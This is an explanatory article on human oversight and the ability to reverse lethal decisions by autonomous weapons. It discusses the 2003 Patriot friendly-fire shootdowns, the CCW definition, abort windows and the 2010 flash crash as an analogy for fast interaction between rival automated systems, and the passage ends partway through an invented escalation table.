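# Human oversight and reversibility of lethal decisions by autonomous weapons

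## What it means to oversee and to reverse a machine's decision to kill

An autonomous weapon is one that can identify, select and attack a target without intervention by an operator. Such weapons have existed for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the United States Navy developed against missiles and aircraft, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. In a single attack, it searches for a target, evaluates the threat, tracks it, fires and assesses whether it has destroyed the target, without input from its operator. Sari (2026) explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that militaries have so far mostly used such systems against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Machine learning and better sensors now allow militaries to use autonomous weapons against more kinds of targets and in more settings.

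States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Much of the discussion concerns human control, which means a person's informed power to decide, limit or stop an attack. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) identify the core problem as the weapon attacking in response to its surroundings, so the person who switches it on does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. Overseeing such a weapon means knowing enough about what it is doing, early enough, to step in, and reversing its decision means calling off the attack before anyone dies.

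### The steps of an attack

An attack has six steps. A sensor detects an object. A person or a computer identifies it, for example as a tank, a radar or a bus. The object is then selected over other candidates. Someone authorises the attack, the weapon launches, and it hits the object.

Many armed forces already use decision-support systems, software that proposes targets or actions to the people who formally decide. Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme, detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images for human analysts, and at least one human decision still comes between its output and any use of force. An autonomous weapon both selects the target and strikes it, with no human decision in between.

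The order of the steps can change too. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a small aircraft that circles over an area and then dives on its target), is launched before it has found a target. It searches a predefined area for radar signals, compares what it picks up with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without further confirmation. As Sari describes such systems, the match serves as approval. The people who launched the weapon authorised an attack on a category of object within an area before anyone knew which object it would be.

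### In, on and out of the loop

A person's place in this sequence is usually described as in, on or out of the loop. When a person is in the loop, the machine waits for someone to approve the attack. When a person is on the loop, the machine goes ahead while someone watches and can veto. When people are out of the loop, no one can intervene once the system is running. Approval and veto differ most when the person does nothing, whether from overload, distraction or a lost connection, because a weapon that needs approval then holds its fire, while one that is only supervised attacks.

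Older defensive systems are fairly well suited to supervision. In *Increasing Complexity* (2023), the Dutch peace organisation PAX says this is because the operator is on the spot, able to notice changes and switch the system off, and because the targets are simply projectiles in the sky, so the operator can understand what might set the weapon off. Distance weakens both advantages. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues point to weapons that operate hundreds or thousands of miles from their control stations, where supervisors know less about the situation and have less time to respond.

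A human in the loop can also decide less than one would expect. *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 post by the researcher Merel Ekelhof on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes an F-16 pilot's routine strike on a military compound with GPS-guided bombs, on an overcast night with heavy rain. Staff at headquarters vetted and approved the compound before take-off. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies to within range and presses the release switch when the computer indicates. Typically the pilot never sees the target. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the compound or analyse the law, and where the risk to civilians is low, may not have to ask tactical command for permission in flight.

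The pilot of an F-16, an ordinary crewed aircraft, decides rather little alone. Ekelhof concludes that control is spread over many people at many moments, and prefers to ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical targeting decisions. In Ekelhof's view, it may be a mistake to ask whether the operator has "meaningful human control", the phrase that has gained the most support in the UN debate.

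This argument is convincing for the F-16, because someone in the chain examined the specific compound and approved an attack on it. It applies less easily to the Harpy, where the people higher up approved a type of radar and an area, and none of them considered the particular radar that the weapon later found.

The same gap has produced a legal dispute. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari argues that this duty concerns the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it when activating a weapon that has yet to find its target. In Sari's view, some of the checking remains to be done after launch, either by the machine or by a person who is still watching. According to Sari, the ICRC expects the user to complete the check before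 launch. That would limit these weapons to situations the user can vouch for in advance.

### The definition of 4 September 2026

The states in the CCW debated autonomous weapons for more than a decade without an agreed definition. In February 2025 the US Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that there was still no universally accepted one. On 4 September 2026 the convention's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a definition by consensus, in a report that also covers human judgement and control.

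*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ...". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", the attack must cause loss of life, and all this must be possible "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

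The word "capable" has a large effect on what the definition covers. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the Group's chair said just before the adoption that he read the test as what a system can do, regardless of its intended use or main function. On that reading, a weapon would seem to fall under the definition even when its crew approves every shot, provided it could also fire on its own. The definition therefore describes a class of machines, with little about how closely anyone supervises them.

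The definition excludes weapons whose users have already picked the target. The chair gave the example of a weapon sent against a particular enemy formation that the personnel themselves have identified. If people name only a class of targets and the system determines which members of it to attack, the definition covers the weapon. It would therefore cover a Harpy searching an area for any hostile radar, but not a missile fired at one known radar. The distinction is less clear when a crew fires the missile with wider search settings, so that it may attack another radar nearby. Delegates saw this difficulty, and in the United Nations transcript of the debate on 31 August, one speaker mentions concerns that excluding "fire-and-forget" weapons, which need no guidance after launch, would make the definition too narrow.

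It is also unclear where a weapon system ends. Earlier drafts, including the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), required components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon. EJIL: Talk! gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have counted as part of the weapon system. The chair maintained that the newer wording, "operating together", means the same thing. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network one sensor may find a target, another node may confirm it and a third may attack, with the roles changing from hour to hour. Read literally, the definition could cover any sensor able to feed such a network, and states might then have to put that sensor through the legal review required for new weapons. The uncertainty also makes oversight difficult in practice, because a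 person can hardly supervise a system whose components nobody can list beforehand.

### Who decides what

The operator at the console is the last of many people whose decisions lead to the use of force. Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli describe the others in *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), a framework published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Political leaders decide whether to intervene. Strategic command translates their aim into military objectives. Operational command turns those objectives into specific tasks for the forces, and tactical command directs the units, crews and weapons that carry them out. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli draw the process as an iceberg, with the use of the weapon as the visible tip and the critical earlier decisions below the water.

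Sari's detailed account of NATO's procedure for planned strikes shows how these levels work in practice. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, defines which sets of targets the staff may consider. Staff then locate and describe candidates and check how accurate and current the intelligence is. Each candidate is formally reviewed to determine whether it is a lawful military objective and whether an attack would comply with the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when the military may use force. Further assessments cover the expected harm to civilians and the priority of each target. Finally, the crew must still confirm that the object in front of it is the one on the list.

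Militaries call this process deliberate targeting, and it takes time. For targets that turn up too late for it, they use dynamic targeting, which compresses largely the same steps and may leave the target less well described. UNIDIR's framework leaves out self-defence and direct contact with the enemy, even though people have the least time in those situations.

Each level also has different knowledge. Staff at headquarters know why they want to destroy a building and may have studied it for weeks, but their picture of it can be hours old. A crew may see a bus pull up outside without knowing how much the attack matters. Everyone with the authority to weigh a last-minute change at the target can therefore miss it, unless the crew can see the target and has permission to stop.

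### The time budget

For a person deciding whether to shoot down an incoming missile, the available time follows from a subtraction:

**time budget = time to impact − detection time − processing time − interceptor flight time**

This example and its numbers are invented. A missile flies towards a town at 700 metres per second, and a radar picks it up 20 kilometres from the town, 28.6 seconds before impact. The radar needs 3 seconds to confirm that the object is real, and a computer needs 4 to classify it and calculate where to meet it. The defending battery is some way from the town, and its interceptor takes 8 seconds to reach the missile's path. That leaves an operator 13.6 seconds to read the screen, judge whether the object is a hostile missile, and approve or refuse the shot.

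This figure is generous because it is based on the interceptor meeting the missile at the very edge of the town. If the defenders want to stop the missile at least 3.5 kilometres short of the town, it reaches that point 5 seconds earlier, and the time available falls to 8.6 seconds. When several missiles come at once, a single operator has to divide the time among them.

| Invented case, one operator | Seconds per decision |
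|---|---|
| One missile | 13.6 |
| One missile, with the 3.5 km margin | 8.6 |
| Four missiles at once | 3.4 |
| Four missiles at once, with the 3.5 km margin | 2.1 |
| Four missiles, two seconds apart | 4.9 |
| One missile at 1,400 m/s | none |

The spacing of the missiles matters more the longer the attack lasts. In a long stream with two seconds between missiles, the time for each decision shrinks towards two seconds, however early the radar detected the first one. At double the speed, even a single missile leaves the operator no time to decide, because it arrives after 14.3 seconds and the equipment alone needs 15. Faster computers would not help the operator much, since they could save at most the 4 seconds of processing. Earlier detection helps more, as every additional 7 kilometres of radar range adds 10 seconds at the original speed.

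When there is too little time for a person to approve each shot, people have to exercise control earlier, by setting the conditions under which the system may fire by itself. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish three types of control, two of which work in advance. Users can restrict the weapon's target types, area and duration of operation, and the size of its effects. They can also control the surroundings, for instance by using the weapon only where there are no civilians. Only the third type, supervision with the power to intervene, requires a person to have seconds to act during the attack.

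An attacker often faces no such time limit. The compound in Ekelhof's example will still be there the next night, so if a crew has only moments to decide on a strike like that, it is because of how the strike was planned. Fleeting targets, such as moving vehicles, fall somewhere between the two cases, and a commander has to decide how much checking to give up for a chance to hit them.

### What people can still take back

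No one can reverse a death, but people can reverse some of the steps that lead to it and some of the arrangements that would lead to the next one. A commander can cancel an order with little more than a message until the weapon is launched. Recalling a launched weapon is harder because it must be able to return or land safely. An operator may also be able to divert the weapon or destroy it in flight.

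Two other kinds of reversal concern future attacks. A commander who has delegated authority to a machine, say by setting a battery to fire automatically, can withdraw that authority and require approval for each shot again. A headquarters or government can end the deployment and remove the system from the field. Neither measure helps anyone the weapon has already hit, but both matter because a machine can repeat a mistake quickly, and aborting one flight does not stop the others. Blanchard and colleagues note that a malfunction can set off a chain reaction of unintended engagements.

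The abort window is the period after launch in which a person can still call off the attack. It ends at the point of no return. The F-16's bombs have practically no abort window, because they steer themselves to the coordinates once the pilot has pressed the switch.

Other weapons accept commands in flight, so their window depends on a working radio link. Suppose an armed drone flies for 300 seconds to its target. A command takes 1 second to arrive and the drone needs 4 seconds to steer clear, so the point of no return comes 295 seconds after launch. If the operator needs 10 seconds to recognise a bus and react, the bus has to be visible on the screen by second 285. If an enemy jams the link at second 120, the point of no return comes at that moment instead, three minutes before impact, and the operator may not realise at once that it has passed.

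The link between the operator and the weapon has to work in both directions. The operator needs to receive images to see a reason to call off the attack, such as a bus in the target area, and needs to be able to transmit the command to do so.

The people who design or program the weapon decide what it does after the link fails. If it abandons the attack, jamming protects whoever is at the target, including people the attacker may lawfully strike. If it continues, jamming no longer stops it, but nobody can correct an error. Armed forces that expect jamming therefore have a reason to choose a weapon that continues. Some safeguards work without a link, such as limits on operating time and geofencing, which confines a weapon to a set area. Blanchard and colleagues list both alongside remote deactivation. An onboard timer can still end the weapon's operation after the link fails, but it cannot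 recognise a civilian vehicle.

For these reasons, an abort button is a weak form of control. According to UNIDIR, most participants in the international debate agree that human control should mean more than being able to abort an attack at the last moment.

### Reliability and predictability

How well a supervisor can use an abort window depends partly on what the supervisor expects the machine to do. Reliability is how often a system does its task correctly, while predictability is how well people can say beforehand what it will do in given conditions. The two are easily confused, but a weapon can have one without the other.

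A landmine is highly predictable because it explodes under whoever steps on it, which also means it cannot tell a soldier from a child. A weapon can also be reliable in trials but unpredictable. If two weapons each recognise tanks correctly in 99 trials out of 100, but one fails only in snow and the other fails without any pattern its makers can find, only the first weapon's crew knows when to distrust it and can leave it behind in winter. The trial score is also weak evidence of how either weapon will perform in a place unlike the test range. Engineers call a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use a distribution shift. When one occurs, a weapon that did well in every trial can still behave in ways nobody foresaw.

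Making a weapon more reliable can even make it less predictable. Blanchard and colleagues observe that a weapon that keeps learning from its surroundings may perform better and adapt to new conditions, but that this ability also makes it less predictable. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a comment on the July draft of the experts' report, accordingly treats reliability and predictability as separate requirements. It urges states to keep a provision that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be both adequately predictable and adequately reliable.

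How predictable an autonomous weapon must be is disputed. Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Blanchard and colleagues object that predictability is a matter of degree, with no natural threshold for such a ban, and that a highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable if it could do almost no harm. They would judge predictability together with other risk factors, such as the size of the warhead and the number of civilians nearby.

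For the person on the loop, however, predictability matters even when a weapon is reliable. To veto an attack in time, a supervisor has to notice that the machine is not doing what it should, which requires a fairly exact idea of its correct behavior. A weapon that is very reliable but hard to predict will rarely go wrong, but when it does, the supervisor has little basis for noticing. Long runs of correct results may also encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

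## Patriot missiles that shot down allied aircraft in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. Its crews can run it in semi-automatic mode, with an operator in the loop who approves each engagement, or in automatic mode, with an operator on the loop who can only veto engagements. An operator can also abort an interceptor in flight, within a short window. This description comes from *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

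During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, the batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

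### The Tornado

The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It was the second of a pair and had just begun to descend.

A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar began to track the descending Tornado. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the aircraft met them. The crew's screen then showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them.

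The battery also sent the track an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code, but received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. It launched an interceptor, which hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly. The crew had followed its rules of engagement for self-defence.

One minute is several times longer than the 13.6 seconds in the invented time budget above. Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the board found that the system would have reclassified it once its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was heading for their radar, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training also focused on generic threats and included little about the weapons Iraq had or how to recognise a false alarm.

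The Patriot crew received no identification friend or foe (IFF) reply from the Tornado. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, which the cockpit may not have displayed. The battery could check the encrypted code, Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted system that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. Loading them might not have helped, though, since a failed power supply could have disabled both modes.

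The crew also lacked a wider view of the airspace. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely on its own, regardless of its computer's mode. The board thought a wider view would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

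Other people's decisions had helped put the Tornado in danger. The planners who wrote the return procedures had not considered the positions of the Patriot batteries. The procedure for aircraft with a broken IFF could only help a crew that knew about the fault.

By the board's account, people made the final decision to fire and had time to think about it. But they had no independent evidence. The computer had already used the missing IFF reply to help classify the track as hostile, so the crew could not treat it as a separate check. Human approval adds little protection if the person can see only the evidence the machine has already used.

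### The F/A-18 and the F-16

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the computers in automatic mode. The system could still track and classify targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

The F/A-18 was lost under this arrangement. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer running the engagement from battalion headquarters, wanted only to prepare and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley writes that the tactical director either did not know about the mode or forgot it in the heat of the moment.

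The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that carries its own seeker and destroys its target by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile for the seeker to find, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18, which was nearby. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White.

The last human decision was an order, and the person who gave it did not realize it was an order to fire. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it judged that there was enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and attributes it to hindsight bias. He doubts that even the launch crew knew for certain what it had hit. His objection is persuasive because the system was reporting a ballistic missile, and the chance to abort was useful only to someone who already suspected that the track was false.

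Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reported that in the third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot bombed a radar in response. A person chose the target in this case, but still mistook the battery for an enemy one.

### Two errors among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls behind the incidents. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The air-defence systems also shared too little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's operating protocol was a poor match for the war. It was largely automatic, and the operators had learned to trust the software, an approach that would have made sense under a heavy missile attack.

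Iraq launched few missiles at the areas defended by Patriot batteries. The batteries engaged nine, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With about 60 batteries in the field, Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to occur at some point.

By the board's figures, the batteries engaged 11 targets, and two of them, or 18%, were friendly. Measured against the 41,000 sorties flown, those two wrongful shootdowns come to about one in 20,000. The friendly share of targets also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. Had it fired 900 and the batteries made the same number of errors, the share would have been two in 902, or about 0.2%.

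| | Enemy missiles engaged | Friendly aircraft shot down | Friendly share of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| Invented heavy attack | 900 | 2 | 0.2% |

A crew deciding whether to believe a "hostile" symbol therefore needs to know how many friends and enemies are in the sky, as well as how often the computer makes mistakes. The Army had trained its crews to trust the system at a level that suited the conditions in the second row of the table, then sent them to fight in the conditions in the first row.

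### Why supervising can be harder than operating

The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley. Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have tolerated a high risk of error. Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where tracks are much easier to misidentify. Hawley calls its software "brittle" there, meaning it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

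When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews first used the mode in combat against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles leave too little time for manual engagement. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft, but none ended in a shootdown, and according to Hawley the Army became complacent after the war. It then cut operators' training and staffed its crews with less experienced people.

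In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper urging caution about the automatic mode, but it had no effect. After the 2003 incidents, a specialist from the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

Hawley's main argument is that supervising an automated system is often harder than operating one by hand. An operator who handles every engagement knows what is in the sky and stays in practice. A supervisor mostly watches a screen on which nothing unusual happens, and people are bad at staying alert when they do that. When something goes wrong, the supervisor is slower to notice it, and then has to work out what is happening and what the computer is doing before deciding whether to intervene. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory for help after the war, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute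 of panic".

Supervisors also need to know more than manual operators, since they have to recognise when the software's logic does not fit the situation. Yet they get less practice, and their basic skills fade. Simulators help only partly, because people are difficult to train for the extreme situations in which their intervention matters most. Hawley concludes that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, even if a person at the console can veto its actions. In his experience, the US requirement for "positive human control" over such systems has often meant little more than having someone in the seat.

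The two shootdowns support different parts of this argument. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado looked at the track and believed the computer, as the Army had taught it to, and nothing in the British board's summary suggests that the crew was bored or inattentive. The F/A-18 shootdown is a better example of people losing track of what their system was about to do. Neither case directly tests the claim about boredom, which Hawley bases on his own long experience and on research into people and automation, including aircraft autopilots. Laboratory studies of overtrust can test parts of it more strictly.

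### What changed afterwards

The quickest change came after a Patriot shot down the F/A-18. The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, stopped them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This shows that commanders can take back a delegated power to fire in the middle of a war. But a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission, so the decision, in Hawley's words, "took Patriot out of the fight". Luckily, no more missiles came. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

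The Army also accepted that the system is not always right and added oversight to the chain of decisions that leads to a launch. Training began to include incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught operators how to query the computer's classification of a track. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every kind of IFF failure.

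Hawley did not think this was enough. As of 2017, training was not much longer than before, and the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

He also blames the way the US military buys weapons. Developers fix the requirements at the start, and the most serious testing comes near the end, when there is little time or money for redesign. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight of AI weapons are largely fixed once a system is in the field, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. The standby order of 2003 fits this view. Commanders were trying to use a procedure to add a check that the software lacked, and the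 procedure failed the first time it was needed.

### The case for automatic fire, and the Aegis comparison

Patriot's main job in 2003 was defence against ballistic missiles, which the Defense Science Board called "a substantial success". The board judged eight of the nine engagements with ballistic missiles to be successes and the ninth a probable one. None of the nine missiles caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces. The board also recommended more control by operators.

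Hawley does not want to abolish automatic fire either, because operators who insist on handling each target can be overwhelmed when many ballistic missiles arrive together. The defence then fails because people trust the machine too little. Armed Forces Journal's *Appropriate autonomy* gives the same reason for the fully autonomous modes on both Patriot and Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system for warships. Many states have accepted this reasoning. Scharre (2018) counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that fire on their own under human supervision.

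The harder problem is confining automatic fire to the situations that call for it. Hawley mainly criticizes Patriot's automatic mode for being nearly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence the engagement. Aegis gives crews more choice. Officers write rules in advance, called doctrine statements, that set which kinds of track the system may engage and how much it may do without approval. For example, a captain can allow automatic fire against fast, low-flying missiles and require approval for anything that behaves like an aircraft. Navy crews learn to choose these settings for the threats they expect, so they have to think about the limits of the automation before a crisis. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned mainly to follow drills and trust the result.

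This seems the better approach, but it has not prevented terrible mistakes. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. More trust in the data might have saved the airliner. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18, as Toropin (2026) recalls in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*. Good settings limit what the machine may do by itself, but a frightened or confused crew can still approve the wrong target.

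### Were the accidents inevitable?

Hawley calls the 2003 shootdowns "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, there is no slack between steps, so one event leads straight to the next. According to Perrow, systems with both properties will eventually have serious accidents, even when everyone is careful.

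High reliability theory holds instead that good organisation can make even very hazardous technology extremely safe. Its proponents cite aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people train constantly and stay preoccupied with what might go wrong. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) sets out both theories and leans towards the pessimistic one. It expresses doubt that a culture of reliability among operators would be enough to make weapons safe when those operators can barely observe the weapons' internal workings.

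UNIDIR argues that safeguards can themselves cause accidents, because every added part can interact with the others in unexpected ways. The F/A-18 case fits this argument closely. Putting the launchers on standby was a safeguard, but it also gave an ordinary order to get ready a second meaning, and there was no further step before the launch when someone could have noticed the misunderstanding. UNIDIR applies the same reasoning to people. A human in the loop is often meant as a backup for the machine, but someone who cannot see what the system is doing may be unable to correct it and may simply end up taking the blame, a position close to the tactical director's.

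The theory also describes a dilemma over who should decide, because complex situations call for decisions by the people on the spot while tight coupling calls for central control. US forces tried both in 2003. The battery that shot down the Tornado made its own firing decision with poor information about the airspace. The Air Force then centralised the decision, after which defence against ballistic missiles became impractical.

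The Tornado case is weaker evidence that such accidents are inevitable. Several of its causes, such as the missing Mode 1 codes, the overly broad criteria and the cockpit warning, were ordinary faults that someone could have fixed beforehand. Hawley says that specialists like him can predict well what kinds of error will occur, but not when or how often. If so, people can prevent at least some of these errors, which also counts against strict inevitability. He complains that the Army had the warnings and did not act on them. He thinks that Patriot units could learn from high-reliability organisations, though in 2017 he did not consider them to be such organisations.

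### The F-15s lost over Kuwait in 2026

On 2 March 2026, in the first days of the US war against Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. In the first official statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had mistakenly shot them down during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. "Air defenses" could mean a ground battery or a fighter, and some people suspected a Patriot missile.

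Automation in a Patriot battery probably did not cause the loss of the three US F-15s. The War Zone, a military news site, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18, a crewed fighter, had shot down all three. People familiar with the incident also told reporters that ground fire was no longer the leading theory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival suggested a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind. If these accounts are right, a pilot attacked three friendly aircraft, and the incident offers little evidence about automatic weapons.

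New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* nevertheless raised the possibility of a software error in a Patriot battery, while acknowledging that ballistic missiles look quite different from an F-15 in sensor data. That objection is weaker than it seems, because in 2003 a Patriot interceptor hit an F/A-18 after the system had reported a missile that did not exist. However, the 2003 case shows only that such an accident is possible, and the reporting from Kuwait suggests that a fighter was responsible.

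## The 2010 stock market flash crash and fast interaction between rival systems

The Patriot shootdowns involved one automated system and the people around it. If both sides in a conflict automate their weapons, each system also responds to the other, and nobody controls the whole exchange. There is little public evidence about such exchanges from real wars, so writers on the subject compare them with financial markets, where rival trading programs have long reacted to each other within fractions of a second. The usual example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010.

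### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash and published their findings in September 2010 in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The main US share indices were already down more than 4% on the afternoon of May 6 when they fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly, according to MarketWatch's summary of the findings.

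At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies, and selling it protected the fund against a fall in the shares it owned. The fund left the sale to a program that was set to sell at a target rate of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute. The program did not take into account the price or how quickly the sale went through.

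This rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. Each resale added to the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster even though few new buyers had arrived. The regulators found that in 14 seconds shortly before the fall ended, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

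By 2:45:28 the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and standing offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level. According to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, the price then dropped 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about half a second.

At that moment an automatic safeguard paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The safeguard is meant to prevent cascades of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The safeguard was set to act when a cascade would move the E-mini's price by more than six points. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. The exchange then reopened trading with an auction. Buyers came back, and the price rose by more than 40 points.

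The pause applied only to futures. The New York Stock Exchange had its own rules for slowing trading in individual shares, but other venues did not follow them. According to CME Group, orders moved to those venues and prices kept falling. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures market began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

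The last human decision behind the selling was the fund's choice of a program with no price limit. People at the fund had, in principle, 13 minutes to switch it off, but nobody could have reacted within the final half-second. The fall ended because the exchange had already written a rule for such a moment.

The crash did not require any program to malfunction. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) compared trading records from 6 May with those of the three previous days and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell.

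### Circuit breakers since 2010

Within weeks of the crash, the SEC was working with the exchanges on trading pauses for individual shares. At first, a 10% price move within five minutes stopped trading in a share for five minutes on all US exchanges. A stricter system replaced this in 2013. Exchanges now refuse trades outside a moving band around a share's recent average price, and they pause trading if the price stays at the edge of the band.

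Other circuit breakers cover the whole market. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 normally stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20% ends trading in both shares and index futures for the day, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Some newer safeguards link related markets. With CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, a pause in a futures contract also pauses the options based on it, which resume a few seconds after the futures do.

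These changes addressed the gap that let Accenture's shares fall to a cent, but small crashes continued. Altmann and Sauer noted in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that "mini-crashes and interventions occur daily" and that people still debated whether the safeguards could prevent another large crash.

### The flash war argument

The physicist Jürgen Altmann wrote in 2004 that autonomous weapons would create strong pressure to attack quickly if both opponents had them. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, calls this the first general description of the problem. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, popularized the comparison with markets. He warned of a "flash war" in Foreign Policy (2018), and in a later interview with 80,000 Hours he described it as interactions so fast that people struggle to control the escalation.

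Altmann and Sauer imagine a severe political crisis in which two states have placed swarms of armed drones close to each other. Each side's software has a split second to react to signs of an attack, and a side that waits may lose its drones before it can use them. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other side or a simple malfunction could start the shooting.

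This example, with invented numbers, shows how a false alarm can grow. Forces A and B each have 100 missiles, which take 60 seconds to reach the other side. Each side's software responds to every enemy missile it detects by firing two missiles at the enemy's launchers three seconds later. Sunlight on metal makes A's sensors report one missile that does not exist.

| Seconds after the false alarm | Side firing | Missiles fired | Total fired so far |
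|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | 2 | 2 |
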